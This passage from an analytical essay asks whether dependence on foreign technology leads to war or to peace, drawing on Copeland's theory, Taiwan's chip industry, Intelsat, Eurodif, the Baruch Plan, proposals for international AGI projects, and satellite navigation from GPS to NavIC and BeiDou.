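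The liberal view may score low largely because of which cases were chosen. If trade prevents wars, its successes are mostly years without a crisis, and a study of crises will miss them. Morelli and Sonno (2017) make this objection in *On Economic Interdependence and War*. Gartzke (2017) also makes it in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, and adds that trade may stop countries from becoming rivals in the first place. One possible success is East Asia, which has had no war between states since 1979. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (2024) presents the region's economic interdependence as a major reason, but concedes that this is hard to prove. *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, reports that the enemies in most great-power wars since 1854 chose to keep trading, which challenges the liberal view's assumption that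 war ends trade.

Morelli and Sonno also ran a statistical test on pairs of countries. For each pair, they calculated what share of the two countries' total imports came from each other. Pairs with a higher share were less likely to have a militarised dispute, though the effect weakened with distance. This supports the liberal view, but the test does not measure what leaders expected. Trade might keep the peace between most pairs because most governments expect it to continue.

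Nobody has a direct measure of leaders' expectations about trade, as Copeland admits. Historians can't survey dead leaders, and living ones rarely answer such questions, so he relies on records of what leaders said to one another in private. Tariffs and similar figures are only rough substitutes. Gartzke objects that if beliefs decide whether trade leads to peace or war, the theory needs to explain where those beliefs come from, and that Copeland explains too little of this. He also warns that cause and effect may run the other way, because states that expect to fight each other often cut their trade first. Something like this happened with Japan, which had largely brought its poor trading prospects on itself, since the United States imposed its sanctions in response to Japanese conquests.

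Patrick Shea, one of the three reviewers, raises another difficulty, the timing of the Pacific war. He asks why Japan attacked only after the oil had stopped, when a state that acts on its expectations should have moved sooner. Copeland replies that great powers try to repair trade before they fight. Japan went through three rounds of negotiation in 1941 and moved decisively towards war only in late November. Copeland also argues that Japan would have used any restored oil supply to attack the Soviet Union, and that Roosevelt therefore kept the embargo in place, knowing that it would draw Japan south. On this account, Japan would have gone to war anyway, and the embargo determined whom it fought. Record, by contrast, describes a Pacific war as the last thing Roosevelt wanted.

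Other explanations give oil a smaller role. Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, points out that assassinations and other pressures had helped put uncompromising men in charge of Japan, and that different leaders might have given way. Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause of the war and thinks pride mattered as well as the threat of economic ruin. Nakagawa places Roosevelt's psychological point of no return in September 1940, when Japan signed its pact with Germany and Italy. The embargo probably explains when and where Japan attacked better than it explains why Japan was willing to fight.

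Shea also disputes how much a cut-off would harm a state, arguing that it can rebuild the industries it gave up. In Copeland's example, its economy should eventually recover from 85 to 100. Copeland answers that its rivals will keep growing in the meantime. If they have reached 120 or 130 by then, the state is back where it started but much weaker relative to them. In AI, where a lead may help the leader pull further ahead, even a short interruption could be hard to make up for.

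### Chips, Taiwan and AI

*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland, 2022) compares China's need for Taiwanese chips with Japan's need for oil. By Copeland's figures, China got more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips from Taiwan, and it could not stay at the cutting edge of AI without them. If Chinese leaders suspected that Washington was about to cut off the supply, they might seize Taiwan before their economy fell behind. In June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if the United States ever imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised Washington to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving the chips, though perhaps not the machines for making them.

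Copeland accepts that President Xi Jinping would object even to this, because it would leave China dependent on outsiders. In the formula, the assurance would raise p, but C would stay high without the machines, and China would have to trust the American promise. Copeland also sees a risk that open trade will help a rival catch up. He wants trade that lets both countries grow without either having to fear a serious relative decline, but this may be impossible if a lead in AI tends to widen.

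Less than two months after Copeland's article appeared, Washington restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips from Taiwan. China has now lived with such controls, in varying forms, for four years without invading Taiwan. Copeland's theory can explain this, because he expected an invasion to bring devastating sanctions and perhaps destroy the chip plants, leaving China worse off than a bad trading relationship would. But the theory could also have explained an invasion. Without an independent estimate of what Beijing expects from trade and from war, the four years of peace are weak evidence for or against the theory.

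In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that nobody can capture a chip industry as Japan captured oil fields. An army that took the factories of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, would still need Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. They also cite reports that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines, can disable the most advanced ones remotely. China would therefore gain little from conquest, and its reliance on the wider network gives it a reason to keep the peace.

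Pham and Scholten think American policy is weakening this restraint. Controls force China to replace its foreign suppliers in peacetime, so it would have less to lose in a war. They recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. This would also fit Copeland's theory, because China could then see how to regain access.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions about a China that can make its own advanced chips. Pham and Scholten would expect it to be less restrained. Copeland's theory implies that it would have less reason to fight over chips, because a cut-off would no longer hurt it much. Which effect is larger depends on why China might attack Taiwan. The think tank Defense Priorities considers the island's chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion. If the think tank is right, and Beijing's main motive is political, promising China chips would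 remove only a minor cause of war, while China's dependence on foreign suppliers would still help deter an attack.

The value of withholding chips also depends on how soon AI transforms economies and armies. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) asks whether this will take two or three years, or a decade or more. If progress is slow, China may learn to make its own chips before the transformation happens, and the controls will have cost American companies sales and possibly made the situation around Taiwan more dangerous. If progress is fast, controls look more useful, but a cut-off would also frighten China more because China would have no time to build a substitute.

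AI chips also differ from oil in that they are not used up, which makes the comparison with 1941 less alarming. Japan burned its oil stocks, so its leaders could estimate when their ships would stop. Chips keep working for years after a cut-off, although newer ones outperform them. Hosted access is more fragile than either, because the user has no stock. A state that refuses hosted access gives up the benefit but avoids a dependence that could later give it a reason to fight.

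## Intelsat, Eurodif and the Baruch Plan: does part-ownership protect access?

A state that fears a cut-off can try to buy part of the supplier. Western European governments bought into American communications satellites in 1964, and Iran bought into a French-led uranium plant in 1975. The Europeans got a working service and gradually gained more control over it, while Iran received no enriched uranium. In 1946 the United States had gone further and invited its main rival, the Soviet Union, to join an international authority that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but the Soviet Union turned the offer down.

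### Who controlled Intelsat

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union led in human spaceflight, but the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a worldwide system with other countries. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Washington could have built the system alone. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it worried that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network serving only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could.

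Intelsat began in August 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's quota set its share of the costs, the satellites and the votes. The negotiators based quotas on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. The British printing of the treaty, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61 per cent for Comsat, 8.4 per cent for Britain and 6.1 per cent each for France and West Germany. Later members could hold at most 17 per cent in total. The founders' quotas would shrink proportionally to make room for them, so Comsat's could never fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

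Comsat could therefore block any decision, and it could win most votes alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, it needed supporters with another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at least one European founder had to agree. If the members failed to agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as a launch or a particular contract, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, and Comsat could go ahead with the support of those three countries. MacAskill and Hadshar report that in practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

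Comsat also managed the system. It drew up the budgets, recommended the satellites and ran the contracts, though the members had to approve any contract above $500,000.

### How the United States lost its majority

The interim agreements required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Both sides expected European technology to improve, so the Europeans could accept a weak position in 1964 and bargain again later. Washington cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite.

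The conference opened in February 1969. In Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), a former chairman of the American delegation recalls that the delegation's first chairman, Leonard Marks, had hoped to finish in one meeting. The negotiations took 27 months, during which Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79. Most members wanted an international organisation to replace the one run by an American company. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and the delegates settled the remaining disputes in May 1971.

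The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) came into force on 12 February 1973. Each member's share now depended on its use of the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. That was still enough to block a two-thirds majority, so the agreement also let the board pass a measure if all but three governors agreed. Comsat kept most of its management role for six more years, then handed it to Intelsat's own staff.

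Washburn thought Comsat accepted all this because its share was going to fall anyway. Total use was growing faster than American use. The United States also needed its partners. Satellites were useless without ground stations in other countries, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. A member that left would have taken some of the network's value with it.

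### The rocket Intelsat did not share

Intelsat's members had a right to use inventions that came out of its contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, and the rule did not cover rockets. In 1965 a presidential memorandum also prohibited launching communications satellites from the United States if they were outside Intelsat. A European member could therefore own part of a satellite and help build it, but had no way to launch a separate one.

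France and West Germany, both founding members of Intelsat, agreed in 1967 to build two satellites called Symphonie. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), they wanted to close the gap with American space technology and give Europe more than a minor role in Intelsat. They also hoped the experience would win their companies more Intelsat contracts, and there was some evidence that it did. Firms outside the United States got none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3 per cent on the second, 6 per cent on the third and at least 28 per cent on the fourth. But Symphonie's cost rose from $40 million to almost $130 million, and its designers gave up one of three transmitting antennas so that it would fit on Europa II, a European rocket that had not yet flown.

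The United States tried to persuade Europe to give up its own rocket. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, the State Department official U. Alexis Johnson told Comsat's president in January 1971 what the United States was offering Europe. It would sell Europe launches if Europe contributed substantially to the space programme that would follow Apollo. Johnson preferred that Europe fund this contribution by abandoning its launcher. The United States would guarantee the launch of a regional communications satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members first agreed that the satellite would not seriously harm Intelsat's business.

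Under the new Intelsat agreement, such findings were only recommendations, which a country could ignore if it had its own rocket but not if it needed an American one. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that two-thirds of the members would back a satellite the United States opposed. Although the United States was about to lose its veto inside Intelsat, its control of the rockets gave it nearly the same power over regional satellites.

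Europa II failed on its only flight, in November 1971. American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* explains that the contract with NASA allowed only experimental and humanitarian use, which ended any hope of competing with Intelsat. The dispute over American launches had already strengthened the French case for a new European rocket, and European governments had approved Ariane in July 1973. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and launched a satellite for Intelsat in 1983.

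The Soviet Union never joined during these years, although the 1964 agreement was open to it. It made few international calls, so its quota would have been small, and it would have shared the 17 per cent limit with every other newcomer. In 1968 it proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, which it set up with other socialist countries in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, and Washburn noted that by 1985 the Soviet Union was also using Intelsat's satellites without being a member. Since it had its own satellites and rockets, it could buy the American-led service without depending on it.

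### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Eurodif was a company that enriched uranium at Tricastin, in southern France, for use in power stations. France founded it in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, but Sweden soon left. In 1975 the Shah's government took over Sweden's 10 per cent through a Franco-Iranian holding company, Sofidif. Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. Iran also lent about $1 billion towards the plant and in return could buy a tenth of the output. France kept the enrichment technology to itself.

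The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for its loan back. Iran later revived the programme and wanted the uranium, but France refused to deliver any. The two governments argued over the money until a 1991 settlement, under which France repaid about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium.

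In the 2000s, when European governments were pressing Iran to give up enrichment and buy its fuel abroad, Iranian officials cited Eurodif as proof that Iran could not rely on foreign suppliers even when it was a part-owner. Eurodif also gave them a reason to distrust Russia's 2005 offer of a jointly owned enrichment plant on Russian soil. They left out Iran's own part in ending the contract, and their argument was convenient because an enrichment plant at home can produce material for weapons as well as fuel. But Eurodif shows the weakness of owning a share of a plant in another country. Iran had a legal claim to money, which France eventually paid, but no way to get uranium out of France.

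Eurodif could also do without Iran more easily than Intelsat could do without a member, because Eurodif could sell Iran's tenth of the output to another customer, while Intelsat's network became less useful whenever it lost a country.

### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for nuclear energy to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining. It would license and inspect all other nuclear work, do its own research and promote peaceful uses. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its full knowledge of how to produce nuclear energy.

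Baruch's plan drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the State Department had published that March. The report proposed spreading the authority's plants across many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

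Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and a large say in whether the controls were good enough. Moscow also refused to weaken the veto, its main protection in a United Nations where Washington could usually count on a majority. It objected to foreign ownership and inspection of its industry as interference in its internal affairs. Inspectors would also have learned much about possible bombing targets.

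The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have changed the result. Stalin had ordered a crash atomic bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet spies had already obtained much of the knowledge the United States was offering to share. But the order of concessions would have troubled any government in Stalin's position, because the lagging state had to give up its programme before the leader gave up its bombs.

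### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar offer Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match the best humans at almost any economically valuable mental work. They add it to the more familiar models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI, like satellite communications, would be mainly commercial but strategically important. Weighted voting let the United States keep control while giving its allies some influence, and interim terms let a small group agree quickly, with only two years between the American law and the treaty. They don't claim that a joint AGI project is desirable overall, and they accept that AGI's military uses would make it harder to share.

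Intelsat's interim terms seem the hardest part of it to copy. Europe could wait for a better deal because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. If AI speeds up its own development, the lead may grow instead, and the partners would be weaker in the second negotiation than they were in the first. MacAskill and Hadshar see a related problem: the United States would be less willing to promise to give up future influence if it expected to become more dominant.

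MacAskill set out a design, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, as Intelsat hired companies to build satellites. Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations.

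The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train such models without permission nor attack members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If countries held all the equity and voted with it, the results would be as follows.

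| Countries in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| The United States and every country except the other founders | 85% | Passes | Fails |
| Every country except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States would have less freedom than it had in the Intelsat of 1964, because at least five other founders would have to agree to any major decision. But the others could not act without it. Permanent terms would replace the draft treaty no later than five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might need its partners much less than at the start.

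### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes selling shares in AI companies to investors worldwide instead of creating a new international body. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under their own government's regulation. Foreign governments and citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares, with any one country perhaps limited to 20 per cent. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

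Bostrom considers this the quickest option, because stock markets and company law already exist and some AI companies already have shareholders around the world. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders, American and foreign, to resist any attempt to seize a company they have invested in. A rival could gain peacefully from the leader's success, which might make it less inclined to race or resort to sabotage.

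### Would China have a place?

MacAskill and Hadshar note that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but they expect a small group of allies to be much more feasible. In his later design, MacAskill invites China as a non-founding member, because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, it could not block anything, since the founders would together have 67 per cent.

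China could also stay outside in good standing if it stopped training frontier models. It would then get cheap but restricted hosted access, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that the members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity. The treaty would divide half of the 10 per cent equally among countries and the other half by population, giving China about 0.9 per cent of the project. If China refused to stop training frontier models, the members would shut it out of all AI-related trade.

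These terms require more of China than Intelsat required of the Soviet Union, which kept its own satellites and rockets whether or not it used the system. They also follow the Baruch Plan's sequence, since China would have to stop its most advanced work before the project had built the AGI meant to reward it. A Chinese government that feared an attack or a broken promise would have the same objection as Gromyko, and a 0.9 per cent share would do little to overcome it unless the profits were enormous and China trusted the members to pay.

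China could accept Bostrom's offer more easily because it could buy shares and keep its own programme, but the leader would get less in return. Bostrom expects rivals such as China to continue their own AGI projects even if they have invested heavily in American companies and trust Washington to respect their property, because Washington might still restrict sales of the best AI. He claims only that shares might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. Washington would also have to relax its rules on investment from rival states.

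### Would members get the technology?

MacAskill would encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. This would stop the United States from simply taking the weights, but it would not give Germany or Japan a model it could run alone. Most of the engineers who know how to build the next model would work for the contractors, for which he suggests Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the project broke up, the United States would probably keep most of that knowledge. China would have no part of the weights and no control over the computers, whether it was a non-founding member or an outsider.

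Shareholders in Bostrom's companies would get votes and dividends, but owning shares in a company does not entitle anyone to its trade secrets. Iran's position as a shareholder in Eurodif was much the same.

France and West Germany improved their position in Intelsat by building their own Symphonie satellites while they were members. A member of MacAskill's project would find it much harder to develop an alternative, because the treaty would limit the training it could do outside the project. Bostrom's model would still allow members to develop their own AI, which makes it safer for the investor but less useful to a leader that wants its rival to stop doing so.

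### Can a minority owner prevent a cut-off?

The United States could not cut China off alone under MacAskill's draft treaty, because deciding whether a country is in good standing counts as a major decision. It would need the support of at least five other founders, and the other founders are all American allies or close partners. China's access would therefore depend on the votes of countries such as Britain and Japan. The list of major decisions does not include the price of access, so the United States could apparently set that with its own majority.

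As a physical safeguard, the leaders of each founder would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, so they could shut the project down if the United States seized it. This would not restore anyone's access, but the threat might deter a seizure. Bostrom suggests a similar system in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send coded approval. A rival could hold one of the keys, although the United States would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese key to computers on its own soil.

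Written promises have not always been enough, even between allies. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing during the Second World War that their countries would continue full nuclear cooperation afterward unless both decided to end it. Bostrom recounts that Congress cut Britain off anyway with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. He adds that Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later law, which leaves the other side with no remedy in American courts.

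Bostrom therefore puts more trust in property rights. The American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue. He acknowledges that the US government has frozen or seized foreign assets in security crises, often with some legal review or payment afterwards. But courts usually award the owner money rather than return the property. In one of his examples, the United States broke an 1868 treaty by seizing the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded them $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land.

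A lagging state that needs AI for its army or its industry would have the same difficulty. The United States could ban exports of the best models to China without taking away any Chinese-owned shares, and those shares might keep paying dividends. The dividends would reduce China's loss if the United States broke its promise, so China could accept an offer with somewhat less trust. But China couldn't use the money to buy the models if the United States refused to sell them.

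Some minority owners would have better protection. The Netherlands, for instance, could answer a cut-off by withholding ASML's lithography machines, though it could do that even if it owned no part of the project. MacAskill lists this kind of threat among the reasons Washington might agree to share control.

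## Satellite navigation from GPS at Kargil to BeiDou

Iran lent money to a foreign plant and got no uranium. The United States, by contrast, lets anyone use its Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, without a contract. But the American military runs the satellites and can degrade or jam their signals. India, China and the European Union relied on GPS for years while they built their own systems.

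### How the signal works

The United States developed GPS for its armed forces. According to The Space Review's *India's indigenous satellite navigation system*, President Ronald Reagan opened it to civilians after Soviet interceptors killed 269 people in 1983 by shooting down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace.

Each satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. The signal travels at the speed of light, so the delay before it arrives gives the distance to the satellite. But the clock in a cheap receiver is not very accurate, and an error of a millionth of a second throws the distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore has to work out its clock error as well as its position. For each satellite,

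c(T − t) = d + cb

where t is the time the signal left, T is the time it arrived by the receiver's clock, c is the speed of light, d is the distance and b is how far the receiver's clock is ahead. The distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates. With b, that makes four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites.

A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so the American operators can't tell from the signal who is using it or where, just as a radio station can't tell who is listening. A phone may report its position to an app, but it does so over the phone network.

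### How the United States can degrade or deny it

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate by adding small, changing errors to the satellites' timing, which military receivers could remove. Lopez reported in the aviation magazine Flight International that this feature, called selective availability, limited civilians to an accuracy of about 100 metres, compared with 10 metres or better without it. The US government's page *Selective Availability* explains that the errors affected the whole world and could not be confined to one region. Civilians had also found a way to correct them, using ground stations at known locations that measured the error and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard itself ran a network of these stations.

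President Bill Clinton ended selective availability at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) promised that the service would remain free and said, citing threat assessments, that the change would have minimal impact on national security. He added that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals to a particular region. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without selective availability. This made its commitment to ending the practice more credible, but the United States kept the ability to jam GPS signals.

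Regional jamming works because GPS signals are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres. A transmitter near a battlefield can drown out the civilian signal while American forces use separate military ones. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, the US government said it could prevent hostile use of GPS in a war zone without disrupting civilian use elsewhere.

It is much harder to cut a single user off from GPS than from a hosted AI model. A jammer has to be within range of its target, and it affects everyone else nearby. Turning off the satellites would be even less selective, since each one's signal covers more than a third of the Earth's surface.

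### Did the United States refuse India GPS data at Kargil?

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani troops occupied about 130 Indian outposts in the mountains above Kargil, in Kashmir. India drove them out by late July. According to a story that Indian newspapers often repeat, India asked the United States for GPS data during the fighting, the Americans refused, and India decided to build its own system.

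Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* attributes the story to a Times of India article of 5 April 2014, almost 15 years after the war, though earlier versions may exist. Officials have apparently never confirmed it. Lele (2016), an Indian defence analyst and retired air force officer, searched public sources and found a few media references to a refusal but no official information. A book by Bharath Gopalaswamy, excerpted in Swarajya's *Why India Decided To Develop Its Own GPS*, repeats the story but notes that there is no official record of it.

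The versions also disagree about what India wanted. According to ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026), India wanted GPS to reveal the locations of Pakistani troops. GPS could not have done this, because its satellites do not detect receivers or soldiers. The claim may confuse GPS with satellite photography. Rao's *Ch 7. IRNSS/NAVIC* gives a more plausible version, in which selective availability made the signal too inaccurate and the Indian military worried about a regional cut-off.

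Indian pilots had some GPS service during the war. *Airpower at 18,000’* (Lambeth, 2012) describes how the Indian Air Force turned to high-altitude bombing after Pakistani missiles shot down a fighter and a helicopter. Only one squadron had GPS when the fighting began, so the air force bought hand-held sets on the open market and fitted them in its other aircraft. Pilots used them to judge their distance from a target with known coordinates, then released their bombs. Vinod Patney, who commanded the air operation, recalled that the results were reasonable when the coordinates were accurate. Pakistan's director of air operations also described the Indian use of GPS.

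These accounts rule out a complete cut-off, which would in any case have required an American jammer in or near the Himalayas. India might have asked for the encrypted military signal or other help and been turned down. But that would only have denied India better access, since the free signal kept working.

### India looks for other suppliers, then builds NavIC

India first tried to spread its dependence across several suppliers. It offered to invest in Galileo, the European Union's planned system, but the Europeans would not give it military rights, and India was uneasy about China's part in the project. Russia offered military use of its own system, GLONASS. According to Gopalaswamy, Russia withheld the codes that precision weapons need, although The Hindu later reported an agreement on signals that would let Indian missiles strike within half a metre of a target.

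In May 2006 the Indian government approved a regional system of seven satellites, according to a minister's answer in Lok Sabha's *Indian Regional Navigational Satellite System* (2006). This was seven years after Kargil and six years after Clinton improved the free GPS signal. The system, later named NavIC, covers India and up to 1,500 kilometres beyond its borders, with an open signal for civilians and an encrypted one for the armed forces. Singh (2018), in *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network*, puts the approved cost at $210 million, which had grown to $528 million by 2014.

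India kept using GPS while it developed NavIC in case it lost access to the American service. It also made GPS more useful by developing GAGAN, which broadcasts corrections to GPS so that aircraft can navigate and land more safely.

India's own alternative to GPS has been unreliable. India launched the first seven satellites between July 2013 and April 2016, but by the end of 2016 all three atomic clocks on the first one had failed. The clocks were Swiss, so India had reduced its dependence on American satellites partly by relying on imported parts. A replacement satellite was lost in 2017 when the rocket's heat shield failed to open, and another reached orbit in April 2018. India has since learned to make its own clocks, but a new-generation satellite failed in 2025.

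Legacy IAS's *NavIC / IRNSS* (2026) dates the failure of another clock to March 2026. This left only three satellites that could provide navigation, one fewer than NavIC needs to give a full position by itself. IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026) reports that India launched another satellite, NVS-03, on 30 October and brought it into service on 3 December, which restored the navigation service with four satellites. NavIC still has no spare, and the head of India's space agency said in The New Indian Express' *NVS-03 to strengthen navigation, but entire constellation best for full service* (2026) that the best service requires the entire constellation.

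Lele told ThePrint that the Indian military still relied on GPS and GLONASS for military-grade navigation. After 20 years and 12 launches, India has a partial substitute for the foreign services but still needs them.

### The missiles of 1996

China's version of the Kargil story concerns the Taiwan Strait crisis. In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired missiles into the sea near the island. *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* (Chan), published in the South China Morning Post more than a decade later, reports a retired senior Chinese military official's recollection that the first missile hit its target but the military lost track of the second and third. He blamed the United States for denying access to GPS and said the humiliation led China to build its own system.

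The article describes this as the first time a senior military official had made the claim, but does not name him. It also links the crisis to President Lee Teng-hui's description of relations with Beijing as "state-to-state", a phrase Lee first used in 1999. The crisis began with Lee's visit to the United States in 1995.

The technical explanation is doubtful too. Selective availability could not target the Taiwan Strait alone, and an error of 100 metres is unlikely to explain a missile's disappearance. Ballistic missiles of that kind steered mainly with their own gyroscopes and accelerometers, which need no outside signal. American warships were in the region, so local jamming is possible, but so is an ordinary malfunction. Later accounts omit these uncertainties. RNT Foundation's *GPS & China’s “Unforgettable Humiliation”* attributes to China the claim that the missiles used GPS for guidance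 and that the Americans altered or denied the signal.

The incident also cannot have started the Chinese programme, which began in 1994 by the government's own account, though it may have increased the programme's urgency or budget. Copeland's theory of trade expectations requires only that leaders expect a cut-off, and Chinese officers had good reason to think one possible. The United States had designed its satellites so that it could degrade the signal, and in 2000 it announced that it could also deny the signal by region.

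### From Galileo to BeiDou

China's first system, BeiDou-1, was cheap and regional. China launched the system's first satellite in October 2000, five months after the free American signal improved, and the system was working by 2003. Forden (2004) describes a design based on only two or perhaps three satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Two satellites are too few for a receiver to find its own position, so a BeiDou-1 user had to send a signal back. A ground station then calculated the position and sent it to the user. The Chinese operators, unlike the operators of GPS, therefore knew where their users were and could refuse service to any of them.

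In October 2003 China also joined Galileo and promised it about €200 million. It hoped to get technology, contracts and a second source of navigation outside American control. The Europeans wanted money and access to the Chinese market. But they reserved Galileo's encrypted service for European governments, and China had little say in running the project. After private financing collapsed in 2007, the EU took over the cost and restricted the sensitive contracts on security grounds. By then China had decided to build its own global system and had launched the first BeiDou-2 satellite.

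China also planned to broadcast on frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted signal, which would have made it hard for Europe to jam the Chinese military signal in a war without jamming its own. China and Europe had been partners five years earlier. Their dispute over frequencies lasted for years.

BeiDou-2 began serving the Asia-Pacific region in December 2012. China completed the global system, BeiDou-3, in mid-2020 with 30 satellites, and press reports put the programme's cost at about $10 billion. Counts of satellites in use vary, partly because some include older ones. ThePrint gives more than 40 for BeiDou and 31 for GPS. China is now a supplier too and has promised Pakistan a military-quality signal. India therefore has to consider that Pakistan, its main adversary, may navigate by a system that neither India nor the United States controls.

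Partial access to Galileo did not satisfy China, although it is hard to know whether full access would have. China was already running BeiDou-1 when it joined Galileo, and a military that wanted to be free of American control would probably not have been content with European control.

### Would they have built them anyway?

The stories of denial may matter less than they seem, because most states that could build a navigation system have done so. The Soviet Union started GLONASS during the Cold War, and Russia completed it in 1995. The EU built Galileo although most of its members are American allies. Some people suspected that Clinton improved the free GPS signal to undercut the Europeans, according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000), but the EU went ahead with Galileo. Japan, another ally, has built a regional system, partly because tall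 buildings block GPS signals in its cities.

These states also had military and industrial reasons to build their own systems, which did not depend on any past refusal. Modern aircraft and missiles need accurate navigation, and commanders will not want to ask another country for it in wartime. A national system also creates work for satellite makers and chip designers. India has offered NavIC to its neighbours as a form of diplomacy.

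But the designs suggest that trust made some difference. Japan began with four satellites that supplement GPS, and planned to expand to seven, which would let it find positions without GPS. India required from the start that NavIC be independent of every foreign system, and China built a system that covers the whole world. C3S, an Indian think tank, quotes S. Ramakrishnan, the director of an Indian space centre, as telling an interviewer that denial of service in a conflict was "a way of arm twisting". A state can hold this view even if it has never been refused service.

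Free access to GPS may still have slowed work on substitutes. Russia let GLONASS decay after 1995 for lack of money, Galileo fell far behind schedule, and India went months in 2026 without a full service of its own. Civilians barely noticed, because GPS still worked. Without GPS, each government would have faced much more pressure to finish quickly. The United States gained a worldwide market for GPS equipment and many years in which most countries had no good alternative.

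An offer of AI might delay a rival's own system for less time than GPS did, or for longer. A navigation system only has to be accurate enough, so a state that starts 20 years late can still end up with a good one. A late starter in AI might never catch up, which gives a state more reason to begin building early, while it is still using the foreign service. But building a competitor may also be harder in AI, because the terms of hosted AI may forbid it, whereas GPS leaves its users free to build one and its signals are simple enough to copy in principle.

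## Huawei and China's campaign against chokepoints

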